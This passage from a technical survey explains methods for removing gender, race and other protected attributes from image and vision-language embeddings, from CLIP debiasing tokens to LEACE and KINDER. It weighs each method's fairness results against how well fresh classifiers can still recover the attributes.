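4. Adjust the tokens to raise the adversary's loss. At the same time, lower λ times CLIP's usual matching loss on ordinary photographs and captions. A larger λ favours matching over removal.

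The main measure was retrieval skew, which compares each group's share of the top search results with a desired share. A group's skew is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its desired share, and the reported figure is the largest value for any group. If the aim is equal numbers of men and women and 63% of the first 1,000 results are men, the skew is ln(0.63/0.5) = 0.23. The ideal is 0, and a list with only one gender scores ln 2, or 0.69. Berg and colleagues averaged the skew over many queries, including adjectives and phrasings they had not used in training.

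In the table, recall is the share of captions for which the right photograph was among the first five results. CLIP-clip is a simpler method that deletes the coordinates most closely related to gender. The table shows it at the mildest of three settings.

| Version | Retrieval skew | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.233 | 85.9% |
| Tokens, adversary only | 0.073 | 64.2% |
| Tokens, matching loss only | 0.247 | 90.6% |
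| Tokens, both | 0.113 | 88.5% |
| CLIP-clip | 0.122 | 82.6% |

With both losses, skew fell by 52%, which corresponds to going from about 63% of one gender to 56%. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stayed within about 1% of the original 68.1%. The rise in recall comes from the matching loss rather than from debiasing. That loss used photographs from the same collection as the recall test, and it raised recall even more when used alone. CLIP-clip had no such training and also lost only about 1% on ImageNet, so the advantage of the learned tokens is less clear than it appears from the recall column.

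Just adding two untrained tokens lowered recall from 85.9% to 70.1%, so the adversary did not cause all of the drop in the second row either.

Adjusting the encoders' own layers against the adversary raised skew to between 0.64 and 0.69, so the result lists contained almost only one gender. The objective rewards wrong predictions by the adversary, and the encoder may have produced them by reversing the association between gender and the queries. Or the similarities may have become too close together for a small adversary to use, while their order still followed gender.

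### Why low skew doesn't mean that gender is gone

The tokens learned by Berg and colleagues' method change the text embeddings, and through them the search results, but leave the image embeddings unchanged. Someone who receives the image embeddings can still train a gender classifier on them, and earlier experiments found that simple classifiers on CLIP's face embeddings are almost always right. The recipient could also search for "a photo of a woman" without the tokens. Berg and colleagues did not train a new attacker on either the image embeddings or the ten similarities.

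Even if a method changed the image embeddings, low skew would be weak evidence that it had removed gender from them. For example, an image embedding could have two coordinates, one for how well the picture matches "smart" and one that is +1 for men and −1 for women. A query that uses only the first coordinate can return a perfectly balanced list, although the second still encodes gender. A random ranking also has a skew close to zero, whatever the embeddings contain.

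Several lists that are each balanced by gender can also reveal gender when combined, like the two coordinates in the PFRNet example. Skew is a reasonable measure of fairness in search, but testing whether gender has been removed requires an attacker that tries to predict it from the representation.

### FairNVT: noise on a separate gender embedding

*FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) replaces the training adversary with random noise. It starts from a frozen vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into small patches and repeatedly combines information across them. It trains about 5.4 million weights, roughly 6% of the size of the transformer. For example, the task can be to detect smiling, with gender as the protected attribute.

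1. Attach two sets of adapters, which are small trainable layers, to the transformer. One set produces a task embedding of 768 numbers for recognizing smiles. The other produces a gender embedding of the same size.
2. Penalize similarity between the two embeddings, and use HSIC to penalize dependence between the task embedding and the gender labels.
3. Shorten the gender embedding to a length of at most 10, then add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 50 to each number.
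4. Join the task embedding and the noisy gender embedding into one vector, and train a classifier on it to recognize smiles. A further loss term penalizes the demographic-parity gap.

The method also draws new noise for every image after training. It produces a new image embedding and fairer predictions for one task, but doesn't change the original encoder's embeddings. The table gives CelebA results before and after debiasing, with the gaps in percentage points.

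| Task and protected attribute | Accuracy | Demographic-parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, gender | 89.6%, 93.1% | 16.4, 9.1 | 5.2, 2.5 |
| Big nose, age | 81.2%, 83.4% | 30.8, 22.9 | 22.0, 11.1 |
| Wavy hair, gender | 84.4%, 87.8% | 37.8, 30.4 | 27.6, 17.1 |

Tang and colleagues argue that hiding the attribute in the representation makes predictions fairer, but their tests on the smiling task suggest that the two effects are largely separate. Each row comes from a single training run with both sets of adapters.

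| Version | Accuracy | Demographic-parity gap | Fresh attacker on gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise or penalties | 93.1% | 14.1 | 98.9% |
| Noise only | 93.0% | 14.8 | 54.2% |
| Parity penalty only | 92.7% | 8.6 | 98.9% |
| Full method | 93.1% | 9.1 | 52.1% |

The noise lowered the attacker's accuracy but did not narrow the parity gap, while the parity penalty narrowed the gap without lowering the attacker's accuracy. The rise in task accuracy from 89.6% to 93.1% did not come from debiasing, since the version with neither noise nor penalties (first row) was just as accurate.

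Unlike the other methods in this section, FairNVT was tested against newly trained nonlinear attackers, including networks with 3 and 10 hidden layers. Given the joined vector, these two networks predicted gender with 52.2% and 52.4% accuracy, below the roughly 57% achieved by always guessing the larger group. An attacker given only the task embedding reached 68.3%. The first half of the joined vector is that same task embedding, unaltered, so a recipient can discard the noisy half and predict gender with at least 68.3% accuracy. The lower scores therefore overstate how much gender information was removed. The attackers on the joined vector apparently failed to learn to ignore its 768 very noisy numbers, and extra layers didn't help.

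The noise does protect the second half, as long as the recipient sees it only once. Two vectors of length at most 10 are at most 20 apart, which is 0.4 standard deviations of the noise. The best cut-off lies halfway between them, 0.2 standard deviations from each, so with groups of equal size even the best possible attacker would be right at most 58% of the time.

Someone who can submit the same photograph 50 times can average the results. This divides the noise's standard deviation by √50, to about 7, and raises the limit to 92%. When Tang and colleagues averaged 50 noisy copies and joined the average to the task embedding, their attacker was right 92.5% of the time. Releasing the task embedding alone would be safer, because it can't reveal more than a longer vector that includes it.

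### FairEnc: four attributes at once in a glaucoma model

FairNVT hides one attribute for one task. In *FairEnc*, Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026) tried to hide race, gender, ethnicity and preferred language together in a CLIP model for detecting glaucoma. They continued training both encoders on Harvard-FairVLMed, a collection of 10,000 eye scans with summaries of clinical notes. Many of the notes mention the patient's demographics, so matching scans to notes can teach the image encoder to recognize these traits.

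The method first debiases the text encoder by changing its training data. The language model Qwen rewrites each note without demographic details, then produces five more versions with random demographic details. A patient might become a 58-year-old Spanish speaker in one version and a 65-year-old Black woman in another, with the same diagnosis. Training pulls the embeddings of two versions of the same note together and pushes those of different patients apart.

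The image encoder has two further loss terms:

- Four classifiers, which share their first layers, try to predict the four attributes from the image embedding. The encoder learns to increase the sum of their losses.
- The method describes each image by its closeness to 64 learned reference vectors, expressed as shares that add up to 1. It then penalizes an estimate of the mutual information between these shares and each attribute.

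The estimate in the second term is zero whenever the groups have the same average shares. Like other relaxed objectives that compare group averages, it can miss differences in how the shares vary within a group. It also relies on batches of only 32 scans, in which a rare language may not appear.

In zero-shot tests, the AUC for glaucoma rose from 0.684 with the CLIP baseline to 0.740. The next table gives the fairness gaps before and after, in percentage points. Here the equalized-odds gap is the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate.

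| Protected attribute | Demographic-parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 9.7, 3.2 | 13.0, 7.0 |
| Gender | 3.5, 2.1 | 8.2, 5.3 |
| Ethnicity (Hispanic or not) | 5.3, 7.3 | 6.9, 11.0 |
| Language | 10.1, 7.9 | 14.0, 11.6 |

Both gaps narrowed for three of the attributes but widened for ethnicity. When Elhabebe and colleagues instead trained a linear glaucoma classifier on the image embeddings, the AUC rose from 0.737 to 0.756. With this classifier, the gaps narrowed for ethnicity and widened slightly for gender.

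The adversary's own contribution seems modest. Without it, the average parity gap was 6.4 points and the AUC 0.739, compared with 5.1 points and 0.740 for the full method. Results varied by about as much across the three training runs. The weight on the adversarial loss, where a larger value favours removal, also needed careful tuning. Halving or doubling it gave an average parity gap of about 9 points, which is worse than using no adversary.

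Hiding several attributes together had erratic effects. Hiding only race and language reduced the AUC to 0.619, while hiding all four attributes gave the 0.740 reported above. Elhabebe and colleagues attribute the drop to large differences in glaucoma rates between race groups and between language groups. That fits Zhao and Gordon's result that enforcing parity lowers accuracy when base rates differ, but it doesn't easily explain why hiding two more attributes would raise the AUC again. The AUC for race and language had a standard deviation of 10 points across three runs, so chance may explain much of the pattern.

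The researchers also tested the image encoder on 1,158 eye photographs from Egypt, again with a linear glaucoma classifier. The parity gap between age groups fell from 4.2 to 1.9 points, but AUC also fell in all three age groups, from 0.751 to 0.717 overall and from 0.810 to 0.735 among patients under 30. The paper presents age as an attribute that the model had not learned to hide, although rewriting the notes had also removed or randomized age.

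FairEnc changes both the image and the text embeddings, so in principle it could help hide protected attributes in embeddings that a hospital shares. But Elhabebe and colleagues don't report training a new classifier, linear or nonlinear, to predict any of the four attributes from the debiased embeddings. Their linear tests predict only glaucoma. The results therefore support the claim that FairEnc makes diagnoses fairer, at least on data like the training set, but they don't show how much the embeddings still reveal about race or gender.

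### A closed-form projection with a utility bound

The third method from 2026, presented by Lian, Hu and colleagues in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees Across Modalities*, requires neither training nor labelled images. It builds on *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023), which debiases models like CLIP by projecting their text embeddings. The 2026 method extends this approach to image embeddings and limits how much the match between image and text can change. It works as follows for the query "a photo of a doctor" and two genders.

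1. Ask a language model for a male and a female version of the query, each in several phrasings, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a masculine doctor".
2. Average the text embeddings for each gender, and scale each average to length 1.
3. Subtract one average from the other. The difference is the attribute direction. With more than two groups, several such differences span an attribute subspace.
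4. Split each embedding into a part along this direction and a part perpendicular to it. Shrink the first part and scale up the second so that the total length is still 1.

Subtracting one average from the other in step 3 cancels most of what they share, such as the meaning of "doctor". The earlier projections removed everything in the space spanned by the male and female queries, which includes part of that meaning.

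Let ℓ be 1 minus the cosine similarity between an embedding before and after debiasing. Lian and colleagues prove that the similarity between an image and a text changes by at most

√(2ℓ for the image) + √(2ℓ for the text)

The proof has three steps.

1. Replace the image embedding first and then the text embedding. The total change in similarity is at most the sum of the two separate changes.
2. Moving one vector by some distance changes its dot product with a vector of length 1 by at most that distance.
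3. Two vectors of length 1 whose cosine similarity is 1 − ℓ are √(2ℓ) apart.

The bound assumes only that all embeddings have length 1 before and after debiasing. It holds for any direction, so it is not evidence that the method has found the direction that encodes gender. This matters most for images, because the method derives the direction from text alone.

Suppose an image embedding and a text embedding each have a component of 0.6 along the attribute direction and 0.8 perpendicular to it. Removing the first component completely would give ℓ = 0.2 for each, and the bound would be 1.26. Lian and colleagues choose a compromise instead. If a is the component along the direction, b is the perpendicular component and E = a + (1 − b)/a, the component that remains is

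(E − b√(E² − a²)) / (E² + b²)

In the example it is 0.24, or 40% of the original 0.6, and ℓ is 0.08, which is also 40% of its value under complete removal. The formula always makes these two percentages equal, so it needs no tuning for each task. The bound becomes 0.80, where similarity ranges from −1 to 1. A much smaller change could reverse the order of two captions, and Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover measures such as recall.

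The measured losses were far smaller than the bound. The table compares methods on two collections of captioned photographs: Flickr30K, where the protected attribute is gender, and COCO, where it is gender combined with skin tone. Recall is again based on the first five results. Skew here is relative to each group's share of the collection, not to equal shares.

| Method | Flickr30K: skew, recall | COCO: skew, recall |
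|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.203, 91.0% | 0.134, 83.8% |
| Berg and colleagues' tokens | 0.129, 87.2% | 0.128, 77.2% |
| CLIP-clip | 0.117, 87.7% | 0.099, 76.1% |
| Text-only projection | 0.141, 84.4% | 0.136, 74.5% |
| Closed-form method | 0.118, 90.4% | 0.101, 81.1% |

CLIP-clip reduced skew by about as much, but it needs attribute labels and lowered recall more. Lian and colleagues suggest that the learned tokens did poorly because they were trained on close-up faces, while these collections show whole scenes. Debiasing both the image and text embeddings also helped. On Flickr30K, skew was 0.134 when the closed-form method changed only the image embeddings and 0.133 when it changed only the text embeddings.

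Gains in zero-shot classification were smaller. On CelebA, the task was to tell blond from non-blond hair across four groups defined by gender and age. The gap in true positive rates was averaged over all pairs of groups for each hair class, and the larger of the two averages fell from 45.0 to 40.1 points. The F1 score rose from 54.0 to 56.5. Applying the method to the text embeddings that guide the image generator Stable Diffusion made pictures of people in various occupations more balanced. For gender-specific prompts with the weakest match between picture and text, the picture showed the specified gender 74.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% before debiasing and 53.4% with text-only projection.

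The main experiments don't test a fresh attacker, but the formula gives reason to expect that one would succeed. The formula always keeps between 38% and 50% of the component along the attribute direction, whereas linear erasers such as LEACE leave no information that a linear attacker can use. With two groups and a fixed direction, the component also keeps its sign, and the photographs stay in the same order along that direction. An attacker that ranks them by this component therefore has the same AUC as on the original embeddings.

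## Closed-form linear erasure of image embeddings: CelebA and CANDID-PTX

Like Lian and colleagues' projection, linear erasers modify finished embeddings without changing the encoder. They completely remove the difference between the groups' average embeddings, but they need examples labeled with the protected attribute.

### From a linear game to R-LACE

The adversarial game becomes much simpler if the adversary is a linear classifier and the eraser can only delete a few directions from a fixed embedding. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) studied this version in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. The adversary chooses its weights to minimize its loss on the protected attribute, and the eraser chooses k directions to delete to maximize that loss. Increasing k removes more information about the protected attribute but also does more damage to the embedding.

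An earlier method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier, deletes the direction it uses, and repeats. This often deletes the wrong direction. Suppose the first number in an embedding is a gender signal plus noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The best classifier cancels the noise by subtracting the second number from the first, so it uses the direction (1, −1). But the group averages differ by (1, 0). Deleting (1, −1) leaves a difference of (0.5, 0.5) that the next classifier can use, while deleting (1, 0) removes the difference in one step.

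For linear regression, Ravfogel's team proved that the best direction to delete is the covariance between the embedding and the attribute. With two groups, this direction runs from one group's mean to the other's. They found no such formula for logistic regression. The search is difficult because the average of two deletions is not a deletion. For example, averaging "delete the first number" and "delete the second number" gives a map that halves both. Their method, R-LACE, allows these averages, which makes the set of options convex and easier to search. It then alternates gradient steps for the classifier and the eraser.

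They tested R-LACE mainly on text. From BERT embeddings of short biographies, a linear classifier predicted gender with 99.3% accuracy.

| Version | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% |

Always guessing the larger group would give 53.5% accuracy. For comparison, Ravfogel and colleagues also retrained BERT with gradient reversal. By the end of training, the adversaries' accuracy was close to chance, but new classifiers predicted gender with over 99% accuracy.

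Their one image experiment used raw pixels instead of embeddings. They shrank CelebA faces to 50 × 50 grey pixels and removed attributes such as glasses and smiling. Deleting a single direction brought a linear classifier's accuracy to within a percentage point of guessing. Removing the glasses attribute put dark patches resembling sunglasses on every face, and removing the smiling attribute blurred the area around the mouth.

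After R-LACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from word embeddings from 100% to about 50%, two kinds of nonlinear classifier still predicted it with over 90% accuracy. The researchers advise using only linear classifiers on the erased vectors, but an owner who shares embeddings can't enforce this.

### LEACE in three steps

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph, Ravfogel and colleagues replaced the adversarial game with an exact formula in *LEACE* (2023). They first proved that embeddings are linearly guarded, meaning that no linear predictor of the attribute beats a constant guess, if and only if all groups have the same mean embedding.

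If all groups have the same mean vector, a linear classifier can't predict the group with a lower loss than the best constant guess. Replacing each person's vector with their group's mean leaves the classifier's average score for each group unchanged. With a convex loss such as cross-entropy, the average loss can't rise, because a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. When the group means are equal, this replacement gives everyone the same vector, so the classifier can only make a constant guess. Its loss on the original vectors was therefore no lower than that of the best constant guess. Conversely, if the means differ, a classifier can beat the best constant guess by giving a small weight to the direction of the difference.

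Of the many linear maps that make the means equal, LEACE changes the embeddings least, measured by the average squared distance between old and new vectors.

1. Whiten the embeddings. Subtract the overall mean, then transform the vectors so that all their numbers are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
2. Find the difference between the group means in these new coordinates and project it out, meaning delete each vector's component in that direction.
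3. Unwhiten by reversing the transformation, and add the overall mean back.

Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, and the men's mean minus the women's mean is (2, 1). Whitening then halves the first number and leaves the second unchanged. The table shows the calculation for one person whose vector minus the overall mean is (4, 1).

| Step | Person's vector, relative to the mean | Difference between group means |
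|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Whitened | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Projected | (0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Unwhitened | (1, −0.5) | (0, 0) |

Deleting the direction (2, 1) without whitening would also make the means equal, but the average squared change would be 3.4 instead of LEACE's 2.5. Each map sends vectors that differ only along (2, 1) to a single output, but LEACE's outputs are closer, on average, to the original vectors.

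LEACE deletes one direction when there are two groups, and at most k − 1 directions when there are k groups. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 grammatical categories from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and still had not fully erased the categories. On the biographies, LEACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to chance about 100 times faster than R-LACE.

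The effect on fairness was less stable. Erasure reduced the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier identified their profession correctly from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap was 0.158 after the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased embeddings. Recipients of shared embeddings train their own classifiers, so 0.158 is the relevant figure for them.

### What equal means leave behind

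Suppose one number in an embedding is normally distributed with mean 0 for both men and women, but its standard deviation is 1 for men and 3 for women. The means are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing. A linear attacker can only rank people by this number from low to high or from high to low, and both rankings have an AUC of 0.5.

An attacker that ranks people by absolute value does much better, because most extreme values belong to women. Its AUC is the probability that a woman's absolute value, 3|Y|, is larger than a man's, |X|, where X and Y are independent standard normal variables. The point (X, Y) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and the woman's value is larger when that direction is within arctan 3, or 71.6°, of the Y axis. The largest possible angle is 90°, so the AUC is 71.6/90, or about 0.80. A neural network can learn this pattern easily, because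 it needs only two ReLU units to compute an absolute value.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop every nonlinear attacker from recovering the attribute without damaging the embedding, unless the method's designer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an embedding could contain the attribute in encrypted form. They suspect that erasing information is at least as hard as extracting it.

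### CelebA after LEACE

He and colleagues measured how much this matters for images. They applied LEACE to face embeddings from four encoders (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE), using 161,840 CelebA photographs of 8,142 people. They formed 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, with one attribute as the task and the other standing in for a protected attribute. They fitted the eraser on one set of people, trained the attackers on a second and tested them on a third. The table gives the range across the encoders, averaged over the pairs.

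| Attacker after LEACE | AUC |
|---|---|
| Linear, trained and tested on the eraser's fitting data | 0.500 |
| Linear, tested on new people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Neural network, tested on new people | 0.863 to 0.903 |

The first result was guaranteed because LEACE makes the mean embeddings of the protected groups equal on its fitting data, so a linear classifier trained on that data outputs a constant. This test does not measure whether the attribute can be recovered for new people or by nonlinear attackers.

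The second row reflects sampling error, because the mean difference in the fitting data is only an estimate of the true one. As a rough upper figure for a linear attacker's AUC, He and colleagues derive

Φ(√((d − 1)/(2np(1 − p))))

where d is the length of the embedding, n the number of fitting images and p the share with the attribute. With 768 numbers per embedding, about 93,000 fitting images and an attribute that a fifth of people have, this is 0.56, close to what they measured. More data would shrink this error, but it would not help against the neural networks in the last row.

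### What the task label already reveals

A useful embedding unavoidably allows some inference about a protected attribute. He and colleagues illustrate this with CANDID-PTX, a collection of 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. The task is to detect pneumothorax, or a collapsed lung, and the protected attribute is the presence of a chest tube. Doctors use chest tubes to drain air from around the lung, so the presence of one reveals something about a patient's treatment as well as the diagnosis.

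| | No pneumothorax | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| No chest tube | 15,871 images | 1,943 images |
| Chest tube | 170 images | 1,253 images |

Pneumothorax appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, a difference (β) of 0.77. Someone who knows only the diagnosis can therefore guess that patients with pneumothorax have tubes. In a random pair of one image with a tube and one without, this guess ranks the image with the tube higher in 78.4% of cases and ties in 20.2%. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 0.886. The general formula for this AUC is 1/2 + |β|/2.

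He and colleagues call this inference imputation, and the formula gives its upper limit. They distinguish it from conditional leakage, which is the information the embedding contains about the attribute among people with the same task label. To measure conditional leakage, they give the attacker the true label and compute the attacker's AUC only from pairs of people who share that label.

If an attacker's ordinary AUC is above the ceiling, the embedding must reveal more than the label does. An AUC below the ceiling doesn't rule this out, because the attacker may rank people with different diagnoses badly and still recognize who has a tube among those with the same diagnosis.

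### Why the two kinds of protection conflict

LEACE makes the groups' mean embeddings equal across the whole population, which is a linear counterpart of demographic parity. Making them equal within each task label is the linear counterpart of equalized odds. He et al. prove that an embedding can't satisfy both if the task label is associated with the attribute and the embedding keeps a linear signal for the task. The base-rate bound describes a related conflict for predictions.

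The proof uses only averages. Suppose a linear score for pneumothorax averages 0 in patients without the condition and 1 in patients with it. If the means are equal within each diagnosis, these averages are the same with and without a tube. The overall average is then 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for those without, a difference of 0.77. In general, the difference is β times the gap between the score's averages for the two diagnoses. The overall means are equal only if this product is zero, so either β is zero or the score has the same average for both diagnoses.

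A global eraser that keeps a task signal must therefore treat the groups differently within each diagnosis. The simplest such eraser lowers every score for patients with a tube by 0.77.

| Average score | No chest tube | Chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax | 0 | −0.77 |
| Pneumothorax | 1 | 0.23 |
| All patients | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The overall averages now match, but the tube changes the score within each diagnosis. The score also barely separates a patient with both pneumothorax and a tube (0.23) from one with neither (0).

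Even perfect erasure across the whole population, as mentioned earlier, doesn't avoid the conflict.

He and colleagues therefore propose a within-label version, Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE). It uses the same three steps but deletes two mean differences between patients with and without a tube, one among those who have pneumothorax and one among those who don't. It deliberately leaves the difference that follows from the diagnosis. The owner needs the tube and pneumothorax labels to fit the eraser, but can then apply the same map to every embedding without labels.

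### Chest radiographs: who bears the cost?

The main encoder was RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest radiographs. Its known training data do not include CANDID-PTX. Untreated pneumothorax means a pneumothorax without a tube, and treated means one with a tube. The rows on each compare those patients with patients who have neither a pneumothorax nor a tube. Except in the last row, the attacker is either a logistic regression or a neural network, whichever did better on validation data.

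| AUC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Untreated pneumothorax, linear | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Treated pneumothorax, linear | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Attack on tube status, all pairs | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Attack on tube status, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
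| Same diagnosis, linear attack | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE reduces performance mainly for recipients who use linear classifiers. AUC for pneumothorax fell by 0.176 with a linear classifier but by only 0.021 with a neural network. LEACE apparently made the information about pneumothorax harder for linear classifiers to use without removing much of it. A recipient can avoid most of the loss by training a small neural network, but an attacker can also train one to recover the protected attribute.

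Among patients, the loss was greatest for those with a tube, as the proof predicts. Before erasure, the linear classifier recognized treated cases more easily than untreated ones, probably because it used the tube as a shortcut. LEACE more than reversed this advantage. It also made untreated cases harder to detect, which may matter more in practice, because a patient with a chest tube has usually already been diagnosed with a collapsed lung.

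TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the linear loss, and part of the gain was on untreated cases, where preserving the shortcut can't help. Its conditional leakage was almost the same as LEACE's (difference −0.004, 95% interval −0.021 to 0.014). The researchers' criterion was lenient, allowing an increase of up to 0.0785, but the interval supports their conclusion without it. With two other encoders, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, TC-LEACE had slightly more conditional leakage than LEACE, by 0.025 and 0.023.

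Neither method keeps tube status private, since the attacker's AUC within a diagnosis is about 0.77 for both. The usual tests would not detect this. After LEACE, the attacker's AUC over all pairs was 0.804, well below the 0.886 from the diagnosis alone, so an owner might conclude that the embeddings reveal no more about tube status than the diagnosis does. By the same test, TC-LEACE would also appear less private than LEACE, although the two leak about equally within a diagnosis.

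### SPLINCE and orthogonalization

SPLINCE, another variant of LEACE, tries to preserve task performance directly. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes both methods as covariance constraints. LEACE requires zero covariance between the embedding and the protected attribute, and SPLINCE also requires the embedding's covariance with the task label to stay the same.

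With a two-valued attribute, this does little to recover the lost accuracy if the linear classifier is retrained. Both methods delete the same single direction and differ only in where they place the points afterward, which retraining can compensate for. On the radiographs, the AUCs of retrained linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009 between the two methods. SPLINCE also keeps the linear task signal by design, so the proof implies that it must leave conditional leakage.

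Orthogonalization, a method that other researchers proposed for chest radiograph embeddings, subtracts the average effect of the protected attribute from each patient's embedding, according to that patient's own attribute. It made tube status easier to predict among patients with the same diagnosis. A neural network's AUC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO and from 0.803 to 0.946 with BiomedCLIP. Part of the average difference between patients with and without tubes comes from their diagnoses, so subtracting all of it from every patient with a tube creates a new difference between patients with the same diagnosis, similar to the −0.77 shift in the example.

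### Small groups and the failed CelebA hypothesis

Only 170 radiographs show a tube without pneumothorax, which left about 100 for fitting the eraser and 34 in each test set. TC-LEACE has to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from those 100, so among patients without pneumothorax, a linear attacker did better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE (AUC 0.651 compared with 0.608). The attacker's validation sets contained only one to nine images of a tube without pneumothorax, so He and colleagues had to choose between the logistic regression and the neural network by their AUC over all pairs, which may have understated the conditional leakage.

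A later exploratory test fitted the eraser on the same embeddings that the owner would release. Within the two diagnoses, a linear attacker's AUCs were 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. A neural network's AUC conditional on diagnosis was 0.740 after LEACE and 0.655 after TC-LEACE. Fitting on the whole release seems worthwhile if the owner has the labels, though it doesn't stop a nonlinear attacker.

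He and colleagues tested TC-LEACE more broadly on CelebA, fixing their hypotheses in advance and keeping the test data sealed. They predicted that, compared with LEACE, TC-LEACE would reduce the part of the linear classifier's loss that comes from comparing people with different values of the protected attribute. Averaged over the 85 pairs, this part of the loss was 0.011–0.014 with LEACE and 0.004–0.007 with TC-LEACE. But correcting for 12 tests raised the p-values from 0.014–0.039 to 0.056–0.109, so the hypothesis failed by their own standard.

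Most of the pairs had only a weak association, and for these LEACE reduces task performance only slightly. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss. In the third with the weakest, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it deletes two directions instead of one. This pattern fits the theory, but the plan did not include a formal test of it. The uncertainty estimate was also weaker than intended, because only 356 of 1,000 random resamples contained enough images in every group. A related prediction, that TC-LEACE would not noticeably increase conditional leakage, held for all four encoders.

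An owner can estimate the cost of LEACE before using it. Suppose a linear classifier separates the two task labels by Δ standard deviations in each attribute group, and β is positive. For pairs that follow the association, such as pneumothorax with a tube and neither condition, the AUC after erasure should be about

Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2)

compared with Φ(Δ/√2) for pairs within a group. A fuller version of this formula, using only the original embeddings, explained 92% to 96% of the variation in loss among the CelebA pairs. On the radiographs it predicted a loss of 0.146 from pairs of patients who differ in tube status, somewhat above the measured 0.128.

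### KINDER: erasing in a nonlinear space

LEACE compares only the means of the original numbers, so it misses the difference between standard deviations of 1 and 3. *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) first transforms the embedding so that such differences show up in the means.

1. Multiply the embedding by random weights, add a random offset and take the cosine. Repeat this 128 to 1,024 times with different weights and offsets to get a new, "lifted" vector.
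2. Calculate each group's average lifted vector, called its prototype. During training, update it gradually with each batch.
3. Find the main directions in which the prototypes differ, and project them out.
4. Pass the result to the rest of the model.

In the earlier example, the average of cos(x) is 0.61 for men and 0.01 for women, although x has a mean of 0 in both groups. Equalizing these averages therefore removes information about gender that LEACE would leave. Higher-order versions of KINDER also match the covariances of the lifted numbers and more complicated statistics. The owner can apply the method while training a model or to finished embeddings.

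Mogharabin and colleagues describe the guarantee as independent of any particular attacker, but their strongest theorem depends on a restrictive model. It assumes that each embedding comes from a hidden vector, which has the same distribution in every group, through a linear map and shift that vary by group. Deleting every direction in which these maps and shifts can differ makes the remaining embedding fully independent of the group. In the example, the hidden number would be standard normal, and the map would multiply it by 1 for men and by 3 for women. The embedding has only one dimension and the maps differ along it, so the theorem achieves independence by deleting the whole embedding.

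The theorem also concerns a different deletion from the one KINDER performs. The proof for KINDER itself shows only that the chosen statistics match across groups after the projection, assuming exact averages and no omitted directions. This follows almost directly from the construction. Full independence also requires assuming that the whole distributions match whenever those statistics do. Otherwise, an attacker can look for differences in the lifted vectors that the chosen statistics don't capture, just as a nonlinear attacker does after LEACE.

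On tweets, first-order KINDER reduced HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence, to 0.975 of its value for the lifted vectors before projection, and the third-order version reduced it to 0.433. The first-order version should make the group means equal, but the measured gap between them fell by only 0.2%.

For images, the researchers report how fair the predictions were. The next table covers smile recognition on CelebA with the I-JEPA encoder and glaucoma detection on Harvard-FairVLMed with CLIP. Each gap is the average of four disparity measures, in percentage points.

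| Version | CelebA: accuracy, gender gap, age gap | FairVLMed: accuracy, gender gap, race gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.1%, 6.6, 2.7 | 73.6%, 4.0, 6.2 |
| LEACE | 90.0%, 6.3, 5.8 | 69.3%, 6.2, 6.7 |
| KINDER | 92.2%, 6.3, 2.3 | 71.6%, 1.6, 5.7 |

KINDER did at least as well as LEACE on every figure here, though it had little effect on the gender gap for smiling. On FairSeg, where the task is to outline parts of the eye, overlap with the correct outlines rose from 81.4 to 83.7 out of 100 with KINDER and to 83.5 with LEACE. All the erasure methods compared on FairSeg improved on the original network, but the researchers had retrained the network's decoder for the older methods, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training.

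The most striking gain on FairSeg was for the worst-off combination of race, gender and ethnicity, where overlap rose from 67.5 to 78.2. In a separate evaluation with three random seeds, average overlap for the worst-off group was 65.9 with the original network, 69.2 with LEACE and 70.2 with KINDER. The standard deviations for both methods were more than 5 points. The rarest combination appears in only one of the 9,432 images, so scores for the worst-off group can depend on very few people.

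None of the image experiments reports how well an attacker can predict the protected attribute after KINDER. The results therefore support the claim that KINDER makes predictions fairer, but they do not show whether it would do better than LEACE against the neural networks that easily recovered CelebA attributes.

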